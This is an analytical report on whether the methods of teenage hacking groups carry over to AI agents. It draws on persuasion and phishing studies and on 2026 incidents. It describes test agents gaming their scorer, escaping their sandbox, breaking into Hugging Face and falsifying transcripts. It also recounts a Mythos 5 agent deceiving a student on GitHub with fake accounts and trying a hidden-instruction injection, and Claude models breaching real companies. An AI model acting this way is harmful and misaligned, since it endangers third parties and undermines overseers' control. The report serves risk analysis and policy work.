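AISI also uses shorter tasks to track how quickly models improve. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Those two models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tasks can't measure the limit of their abilities. AISI was already testing newer models by July, so its spring results probably understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

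### Out-arguing champion debaters

The young hackers depended more on talking to people than on exploiting flaws. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people change minds. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who had chatted about something unrelated.

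The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
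|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This result is useful because participants gave up money rather than just changing an opinion on a scale.

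The last row of the table matters most for phone calls. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write short messages at a human pace, its lead disappeared. A phone call imposes a similar limit because a caller can't say hundreds of words in a second. A tie with coached champion debaters is still impressive, but the results give no reason to expect an AI caller to be more persuasive than the best human callers.

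Persuading a volunteer differs from deceiving a help desk worker. The participants had no security rules to follow and wouldn't get into trouble for changing their minds. A help desk worker has to decide whether the caller is a particular employee, and a good argument doesn't settle that. The AI seemed to win by supplying a lot of information quickly, whereas an impostor mostly needs a few correct details and a believable manner. In one respect, help desk staff may be easier to persuade, because their job is to help callers, while some of the participants started out disagreeing.

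### Emails that AI wrote

Studies of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal logins or install malicious software, come closer to what the hackers did. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from within the organization were as effective as those written by communications professionals. Tyler Buchanan's group similarly sent employees text messages that appeared to come from their own company. The comparison would be more useful if the human writers had been experienced criminals.

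Testing personalized phishing on unsuspecting people raises ethical problems, so some researchers ask participants to rate messages instead. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used such ratings to compare AI-written emails, personalized with public social media data, with phishing emails that criminals had sent. Ratings are weaker evidence than a test on unsuspecting people, because participants may read the emails more carefully than a busy employee would, and they lose nothing if they are wrong.

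Neither study tested phone calls to help desks, which Scattered Spider came to rely on. A caller has to sound like a particular employee and answer unexpected questions at once, while the writer of an email has time to revise it. The university study is some evidence that AI could write the messages for a campaign like Buchanan's, but weak evidence about whether AI could talk a help desk into resetting a password.

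### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got past the controls that were meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents used a message board that one of them had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

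The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. Some tasks were impossible because of a mistake, so the agents given them looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so their answers would have passed.

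Hugging Face had instead concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to the test, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR's explanation is better supported because its investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from activity on its systems.

The break-in began on July 10, when an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, OpenAI reported. Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider also started with leaked credentials, though they often had to buy them.

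The next step took more skill. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information, including credentials for the company's systems. Other agents did the same, and that afternoon one found a way to run commands on the servers. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets.

After that, the attack again looked more like the work of Lapsus$. The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's remote-access network, cloud accounts, code repositories and workplace messaging. They used some of these to gain further access, and downloaded four private repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands in a single server process to having administrator rights over several groups of machines.

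During the same tests, the agents also exploited zero-days in software that OpenAI was using, which researchers had not seen Lapsus$ or similar groups do. The agents therefore used more technical skill to get in than the teenagers usually showed. None of the steps in OpenAI's account of the break-in depended on deceiving a Hugging Face employee, although deceiving people was the teenagers' main talent.

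### How 700 agents worked together

The message board served some of the same purposes as the hackers' Telegram channels. Agents used it to share credentials and tools, ask for help and divide up work. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents also developed short commands for claiming a job or stopping another agent from interfering with it, but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

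Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own results but would give the others useful information. METR found that this let the agents learn things none of them could have learned alone.

The agents also switched targets quickly, with hundreds dropping what they were doing to join the attack on Hugging Face once the first trick worked. METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. They acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because it might help the group.

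It is less clear how much the agents' numbers helped, because METR couldn't determine how much of their coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR doesn't know why, and it is unknown how long they would have continued otherwise.

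The model behind most of the attack was also unusual, because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and didn't intend to release it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part too, without the safeguards in the version customers use. One of them reproduced the method for running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said the cuts it didn't mark left out nothing important to its conclusions. Other sources also support the basic facts of the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI found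 that its agents had taken credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

Poor supervision gave the agents more time. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. It shut the system down, then resumed its security tests two days later. Hugging Face detected the July break-in with the help of AI and cut off the agents' access on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

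### Fake identities on GitHub

Later that month, agents in one of AISI's own tests attacked real people. The agents had to break into a practice network, and AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

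Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online. The 21 percent is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do in other settings.

The most serious case happened on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. A Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a real project there was connected to its target. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and submitted a code change with malicious software hidden in it.

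Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas with no role in the project, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered the code to make it look harmless and argued with him in the public discussion. Then it used a second account to pose as another user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the two accounts wouldn't seem coordinated.

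The deception partly worked. Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realized he was arguing with an AI agent and had begun to doubt his own conclusion. But when he ran the code in an isolated environment and examined it with Claude's help, he confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented names, and some of the emails contained malicious downloads. It tried to trick the maintainer's AI coding assistant too, by hiding instructions in a bug report that the assistant might read and follow. The episode lasted about a day and a half.

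Much of this resembles how Scattered Spider's callers researched and deceived their targets. Writing the malicious program and a believable code change took more technical skill, but the plan still depended on a person agreeing to it.

The agent failed in a setting that made deception difficult. Anyone could read the proposed code and the argument about it, so a stranger could warn the maintainer, who had time to decide. A help desk worker usually has to decide alone while the caller waits. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because only an alert person had stopped the agent.

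AISI could not establish whether the agent understood that the people were real. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed without going outside the test, but agents also went outside it in some runs with correct instructions. These doubts make it hard to judge what the agent intended, but they matter less for judging its ability, since its messages would have been just as convincing to the person reading them whatever it intended.

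### Weak passwords again

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest methods. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organizations, the earliest in April. The models were looking for a fictional target, and their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access.

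Anthropic said that the models had exploited basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and parts of systems that required no login, rather than complex flaws. In one run, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others, found a company that had left credentials on an exposed page, and broke into its application. Mirai had found cameras, and the firewall attacker had found easy victims, in a similar way. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In four other runs, an older model continued its attack after recognizing that it was in a real company's systems, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.

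The remaining case took more skill and much more persistence. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and tried to publish it on a public site that programmers use. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

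In all but six of the 141,006 runs, the models weren't trying to attack real organizations, so the six runs don't give a success rate. The victims' experience is more informative. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published its account on July 30, and neither had noticed the break-in.

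## Whether the groups' success carries over to AI agents

AI agents have now used several of the young hackers' methods, both in criminals' hands and in tests that went wrong. They have collected stray passwords, invented identities and kept trying after they failed. It is tempting to conclude that even fairly ordinary agents could do what the hackers did, or worse. That argument has five steps:

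1. The groups broke into strong organizations without expert skill.
2. What they had instead was deception, credentials they found or bought, and persistence.
3. AI agents can supply these more cheaply than people can, and without tiring.
4. So agents below expert level can cause comparable breaches.
5. Such breaches can amount to a catastrophe.

If any of the five fails, the teenagers' record is no longer much of a reason to expect AI agents to cause a catastrophe, though they might still cause one in some other way.

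### How skilled the hackers were

The main evidence that the groups lacked expert skill is that researchers saw no zero-days in the attacks the Board studied. Judges have also remarked on the "apparent ease" with which people at home can damage important public institutions, a phrase Haddon-Cave (2018) quoted from an earlier judge when sentencing another hacker in *The Queen v Kane Gamble*.

The groups may have been more capable than their attacks suggest. They didn't need zero-days to succeed, so their attacks don't show whether they were able to use them.

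The Cyber Safety Review Board did find signs of technical depth. Some intruders disabled security software with malicious drivers. Drivers let the operating system control hardware, and they run with more privileges than ordinary software. The intruders had signed theirs with certificates stolen from another victim so that computers would treat them as legitimate. The Board also listed a tool called BlackLotus, which loads before the operating system. This helps it start before the software meant to catch it.

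Having such tools doesn't prove that the hackers could have written them. The Board said the groups generally used other people's tools, and that some groups had better ones than others. The driver attack was described in a security firm's report on Scattered Spider, so it isn't evidence about Lapsus$. Still, somebody had to know when such a tool would help and how to make it work on a victim's computers. The Board credited this community with an "extensive understanding" of what to do after getting in.

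Some attackers also knew how the target's business and its engineers worked. The people who attacked Okta knew that a support contractor's computer could lead them to Okta's customers, so they didn't have to break through the customers' own defences. Few people would call this kind of knowledge a hacking skill, and a purely technical exam wouldn't test it.

The judge in the Transport for London case went further than the Board. He found that Owen Flowers had "a very sophisticated knowledge" of how to hack to the greatest effect, according to remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. Infosecurity Magazine sums up his view of both defendants as "high expertise". But he was deciding how much allowance to make for their youth and neurodivergence, not comparing them with professional security testers. He made less allowance because he thought they understood what they were doing.

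The lawyers' descriptions are even less useful as a measure. LBC reports that the prosecutor called the pair "experienced and talented hackers", while Flowers's barrister called him an "immature child trying to show off online". Each lawyer had an obvious reason to choose those words, and both descriptions could be true of the same 17-year-old.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades test tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, which gives a rough yardstick for the hackers' experience. An apprentice has one to three years in security, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert more than ten. Thalha Jubair began offending at 14 and was 18 when he broke into Transport for London, so by years alone he was a practitioner. Years of crime aren't the same as years of professional work, and he may have learned faster or more narrowly,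 but he probably wasn't a beginner. Krebs reported that many of Scattered Spider's core members joined through online games in their early teens and had been perfecting their social engineering for years.

That practice shows in their phone calls. *Four Key Players Drive Scattered Spider* (Uren, 2025) quotes the ransomware response firm Coveware, which listened to recordings from companies the group attacked and heard the same two or three people making the calls each time. The group wouldn't have needed to keep using the same callers if anyone with a confident voice could talk a help desk into a reset.

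Some of these hackers were experts at deceiving people, so the claim that they lacked expert skill is true only if "expert skill" means finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

### The failures nobody hears about

These groups also seem more successful than they are because people remember the attacks that worked. Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's Cyber Division, estimated that Scattered Spider had 1,000 members, according to CyberScoop's *Potent youth cybercrime ring made up of 1000 people FBI official says*. He said that many of them don't know each other directly. The FBI puts The Com as a whole in the thousands, CyberScoop reported after the arrests of Jubair and Flowers.

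Nobody has counted how often these hackers tried and failed. PC Gamer's *One UK national arrested in joint US operation* says most cyber attacks fail, which is plausible, but it gives no count either.

Suppose that each of 1,000 teenagers has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a famous company in a given year. About ten will succeed, and newspapers will report on them but not on the roughly 990 who fail. A reader could easily come to believe that any determined teenager can break into such a company, when only about one in a hundred did.

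Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same people keep turning up. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that Jubair was one of four principal members of Scattered Spider. Uren reports that Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, another security firm, estimates the group has two to four senior operators. US prosecutors link Jubair to about 120 intrusions, and Uren says the group has broken into "hundreds" of companies since 2022. If both figures are roughly right, one person took part in a large share of the break-ins.

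The estimates of 1,000 members and four leaders are compatible, because a few capable people choose the targets and draw on a large community for help. The community also works as a talent search, since a handful of the thousands of young people who try hacking turn out to be extremely good.

This matters for AI because a model, unlike a talented caller, can be copied. Suppose that four members of a 1,000-person scene succeed in half their attacks, and the other 996 succeed once in 1,000. If each member attacks one company, the scene gets about three break-ins, two of them by the four. Replacing the people with 1,000 copies of one AI agent would produce about one break-in if the agent is as good as a typical member, and about 500 if it is as good as one of the four.

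Real copies would do worse than that, because they would share the same blind spots and their victims would start warning each other. But the example shows why the hackers' fame is a bad guide to what a mediocre agent can do, and how quickly agents' results could improve once a model matches the groups' best members.

### Money and accomplices

The groups also bought help, which the list of deception, found credentials and persistence leaves out. They paid brokers for logins, shop workers for SIM swaps and insiders for access. Kaiser describes Scattered Spider's senior operators as project managers who coordinate with brokers, ransomware suppliers and negotiators, which makes the group sound more like a small contracting business than a gang of persistent teenagers.

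Persistence also explains less of the groups' success than it seems to. Extra attempts soon stop helping against a single company that reports suspicious calls. The groups got around this partly by using judgement to choose weak points, such as suppliers and outsourced help desks. An agent that copied only their persistence would be relying on the part of their approach that a watchful company can most easily defeat.

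### What AI agents can already supply

AI agents' clearest advantage is that they can work long hours. After the Mexican case, Curtis Simpson, the chief executive of Gambit Security, said that AI "doesn't sleep" and "collapses the cost of sophistication to near zero", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers*. Simpson has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells security, but others have measured the cost.

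AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run in its simulated company network cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even the most expensive run cost far less than the $500 to $1,000 that a bribed shop worker might take for one SIM swap.

The DeepSeek model was cheaper to run but also got less far into the network, so a fairer comparison uses tasks that both models solved every time. On those, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. Simpson's "near zero" is only a slight exaggeration for work that a cheap model can do reliably, but it doesn't apply to work that the model can't do however many times someone runs it.

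One model can also write deceptive messages to employees in dozens of languages, whereas a group needed members who spoke each language it used. Cliff Neuman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that attackers can now tailor a message to each target with fewer of the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give such messages away. The newspaper calls social engineering the most common use of AI in hacking so far. None of the six AI break-ins in 2025 and 2026 depended on it, but the newspaper's example is email fraud that tricks people out of money, a different and much more common crime.

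Searching a company's documents may suit agents even better. Lapsus$ found administrators' passwords by reading chat channels, wikis and support tickets, but a few people could read only so much before someone noticed them. A language model can read thousands of pages in the time a person takes to read a few. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also got further by using credentials they had collected.

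Agents can also work in parallel. The groups had to divide a few skilled people among their targets, while the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites ran dozens of break-ins at once.

### What they may not be able to supply

Phoning a help desk is harder for an AI agent than writing a message, and the persuasion and phishing studies are weak evidence about it because they tested written messages. AI can imitate voices, but an agent would need more than a convincing voice to succeed.

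The caller also has to notice when the help desk worker starts to doubt him, so that he can change his story or hang up before the worker reports him. The agent on GitHub did something similar in writing when it introduced a second false identity, but it was responding to open disagreement, whereas a help desk worker's doubt may show only in a slower tone of voice.

Phone numbers are a more ordinary obstacle. An agent can't carry out a SIM swap without an accomplice, an account or money. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 couldn't even get the phone number it needed to open an email account.

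Paying insiders raises the same difficulty and also requires trust. An employee who takes a bribe risks prison and wants some reason to believe that the briber will pay and keep quiet. An agent could send the offer, and could transfer cryptocurrency if it had any. It is uncertain whether an employee would accept an offer from a stranger who never speaks or meets anyone, though Lapsus$ also recruited through anonymous messages.

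All these limits apply to an agent working alone. A criminal who uses agents can make the phone calls himself, which may be more dangerous than an agent alone. To take invented figures, suppose a crew spends five hours on research and calls for each victim, then 35 hours inside the victim's network. It can attack one company in a 40-hour week. If agents did all the work inside the network, the same crew could attack eight. In general, when machines take over the slow part of a job, the people who do the rest can take on much more work.

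Two or three gifted callers would then matter even more than they do now, because each could get access for many agents, so arresting them would also prevent more harm.

### Which restraints get weaker

Fear of prison, which can't restrain an agent, did little to restrain the best-documented hackers either. Flowers was already on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies when he attacked Transport for London. Police had visited him the previous October about hoax emergency calls, and he had declined their offer of a programme to steer him towards legal work. He broke his bail conditions twice after the London attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine. LBC reports that the court heard that even in prison he bought illegal phones and searched for logins to the Ministry of Justice and to the Crown Prosecution Service, which was prosecuting him.

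Jubair was serving an 18-month youth rehabilitation order at the time of the attack. The judge said his record showed persistence "undeterred by police involvement and court appearances".

Fear of arrest mainly deters people who never start hacking, and who therefore never appear in court. Some of them might be willing to type an instruction to an AI agent even though they would never dare to phone a help desk and lie. If so, the main effect of AI would be to bring in new attackers, while existing attackers might change very little.

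Arrests also take skilled people out of action, but this effect is likely to weaken. Scattered Spider slowed down around the time police arrested five suspects in 2024, though Uren treats this as circumstantial evidence. He had doubted that arrests could work against a community of 1,000, but became more hopeful when researchers concluded that the community depended on about four people. John Hultquist of the security firm Mandiant was less hopeful because he thought many of the others were easy to replace, though he agreed that a few had unusual skill. If part of that skill comes from an AI model, other people can still use the model after police arrest one user.

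Boasting helped to catch the teenagers. AI agents have no social reason to boast, but the people who run them do, and they may be caught the same way. Those people have also been careless so far, though criminals will probably become more careful, as they did with earlier tools.

### Which restraints are new

An AI company can close an attacker's account, a control that did not exist for teenagers using a phone. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts after the Mexican break-ins, the Los Angeles Times reports, but the attackers had already taken the data, so the bans protected only later victims. It is also unclear how well refusals worked. OpenAI said its models had refused the attackers' requests, while Gambit said the attackers had used ChatGPT to analyse data and plan their movements. Both statements could be true if they refer to different requests.

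A company can also improve a safeguard for all its users in a day, whereas police have to find hackers one by one. This is a considerable advantage, but the company has it only while it controls the model.

Records of what an agent did are another new source of evidence. In the Transport for London case, the evidence against Jubair was overseas, and the CPS had to get it through foreign prosecutors. The National Crime Agency says prosecutors also charged Jubair with failing to hand over the passwords for his devices. An AI company that stores its customers' sessions would have a timestamped record of each instruction and each step that followed, without needing those passwords. A program could search those records for signs of an attack while it was still going on.

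Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face and the student on GitHub did, but two successes are little evidence of how often it would help an ordinary company. Help desks might benefit most from practice. The Board described a company that trained its staff with real attempts to deceive them by phone, and AI could make such practice calls cheap enough to repeat every week.

Neuman told the Los Angeles Times that defenders have to be secure all the time, while attackers have to be right only once. That is a fair description of breaking into a network, but once inside, the intruder has to take dozens of steps without anyone noticing, and a defender who notices one of them may be able to end the attack. If AI makes defenders more watchful inside their networks, it will help them where the odds already favour them. Simpson may be right that no investment in prevention could have made the Mexican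 attack impossible, but a company can stop most attacks from getting far without making them impossible.

### Agents below expert level

The argument from teenage hackers is about agents below expert level, so it no longer applies to the strongest models of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview could finish AISI's simulated attack by April, and OpenAI's agents exploited zero-days in July, so the teenagers' example isn't needed to show what such models can do. The argument matters for cheaper models, and above all for open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers.

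GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model of June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared it with the strongest American models on two kinds of test. In one, the model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The other is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

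| Model | Attacks on browser flaws (share of possible score) | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

GLM-5.2 is clearly weaker, especially at building attacks. But Lapsus$ hardly used that skill, so the gap may be a poor guide to how well the model could search a company's chat channels for a password.

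AISI's simulated company network is a closer test of what intruders do after logging in. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task. The task was easier because the network had no defenders, but AISI made no special effort to improve the model's performance.

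Safeguards did little to restrain these models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack. Refusals also matter less for an open-weight model, because users who run it themselves can remove them.

Weaker agents have caused breaches, including those at the 14 companies attacked from Addis Ababa, but none has done as much harm as the attacks on Marks & Spencer or Transport for London.

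The evidence partly supports the claim that the groups' success carries over to AI agents. Agents below expert level can break into many organizations with neglected systems, but the evidence that they can cripple a well-defended organization without a capable person's help is still weak.

That judgement may not last long. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The biggest recent jump among closed models came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match them between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, since its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. It had not yet tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model due for release at the end of July.

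### What happened and what could have happened

If a catastrophe means many deaths, or the loss of an essential service across a country for weeks, nothing the groups did comes close. In several cases, though, people have described a much worse outcome that the attackers narrowly missed.

| Attack | What happened | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| Transport for London | £29 million in losses and recovery costs, plus £10 million in claimed lost income; trains kept running | Up to £56 billion if the network had closed |
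| SSM Health and Sutter Health | Police arrested Flowers during the attack | Locked hospital computers and a risk to patients |
| Okta | Intruders looked at two customers' accounts | Access to many of roughly 15,000 customers |

The largest documented losses come from retailers. Marks & Spencer estimated £300 million in lost operating profit, and the Co-op £107 million. Adding the £39 million from Transport for London gives £446 million, which includes the two retailers' losses even though their link to Scattered Spider is unproven. The feared loss of £56 billion is about 125 times that total.

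The hospital case is the most worrying, because the harm would have been to patients and luck played a part in preventing it. The National Crime Agency says the two health systems had been "infiltrated and damaged", but the judge said Flowers's arrest had deprived him of the chance to cause "substantive damage". The judge's account is probably safer to rely on, since his sentence had to reflect what Flowers had actually done.

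The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because it isn't clear that anyone tried to cause one. These hackers wanted money and recognition, and wouldn't have gained either by killing a patient or shutting down a city's trains. Someone with other motives might use the same access differently. An AI agent that pursued a goal without regard to the consequences might also do great harm that nobody intended.

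Access to a company's office computers doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of what the company runs. London's trains and Uber's apps kept running despite the break-ins. To stop trains or poison a water supply, an attacker would usually need to get from the office network into separate equipment and understand how it worked. The teenagers' methods might help an attacker reach that equipment, but nothing in their record shows that they could understand how it worked.

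A catastrophe might instead consist of many ordinary attacks at once. If 100 companies each lost as much profit as the Co-op, the total would be £10.7 billion. The damage could be even greater, because the victims would all need the same few repair specialists, and shops couldn't easily borrow stock or systems from competitors that were also offline. Agents would make this outcome more likely than teenagers did, since there were too few teenagers to attack 100 large companies in a week. Agents would have to combine the breadth of the website campaign with the depth of the attack on the Co-op, and none has yet done so.

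### Rules that wait for expert skill

A rule for AI models can require developers to add safeguards or limit who can use a model once it reaches expert-level skill, for example by matching a specialist at finding and exploiting software flaws. The young hackers' record is an objection to such a rule, because they did enormous damage without showing that kind of skill. A model could fall below the threshold and still be able to do most of what they did after logging in.

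The objection is partly about what the tests measure. AISI's tasks cover subjects such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Of the 70 tasks in its comparison of open and closed models, 18 are for people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. A rule based on the expert tasks would use only those eight, so one task that happened to suit a model could raise its score by 12.5 points. The rule would also ignore the 43 tasks in the two easiest levels, which may be closer to what Lapsus$ needed.

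One remedy is to count autonomy and scale as well as skill. Autonomy is how long a model can keep working towards a goal without help, and scale is how many targets it can attack at once and at what price. Both mattered in the campaign against 1,200 websites, which an expert would have needed a large staff to carry out by hand. A rule that counted only skill would rank a model that solves one hard puzzle as more dangerous than one that can work through a thousand easy targets overnight.

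There are good reasons to hesitate before treating autonomy or scale as a sign that a model is dangerous. Nearly every useful agent can work for hours without help, and companies buy agents for that reason. A rule that treated autonomy as dangerous in itself would cover ordinary programming assistants and the tools defenders use to test their own systems. Scale is even harder to attribute to a model, since it depends mostly on the user's budget, and Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices without any AI.

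Supporters of a skill threshold can also point out that weaker agents have caused no known loss as large as the retailers'. But expert skill does seem to change what agents can do, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If developers will accept only a few restrictions, regulators may want to save them for the models most likely to need them.

The case for adding autonomy seems stronger than the case for adding scale, provided that the test measures autonomous intrusion rather than a general ability to work alone. A tester could give a model an ordinary employee's login to a simulated company monitored by defenders, then record how often it gains administrator rights, how long it takes and how much it costs. This test would count searching for stray passwords as well as using clever exploits. It would leave out the phone call used to get the login, so the tester would have to assume that a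 person had already made it.

The scale of attacks is easier to control through accounts, because a company that runs its own model can see when one customer is attacking hundreds of targets. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor other people's copies or withdraw them, so it has to test the model before release.
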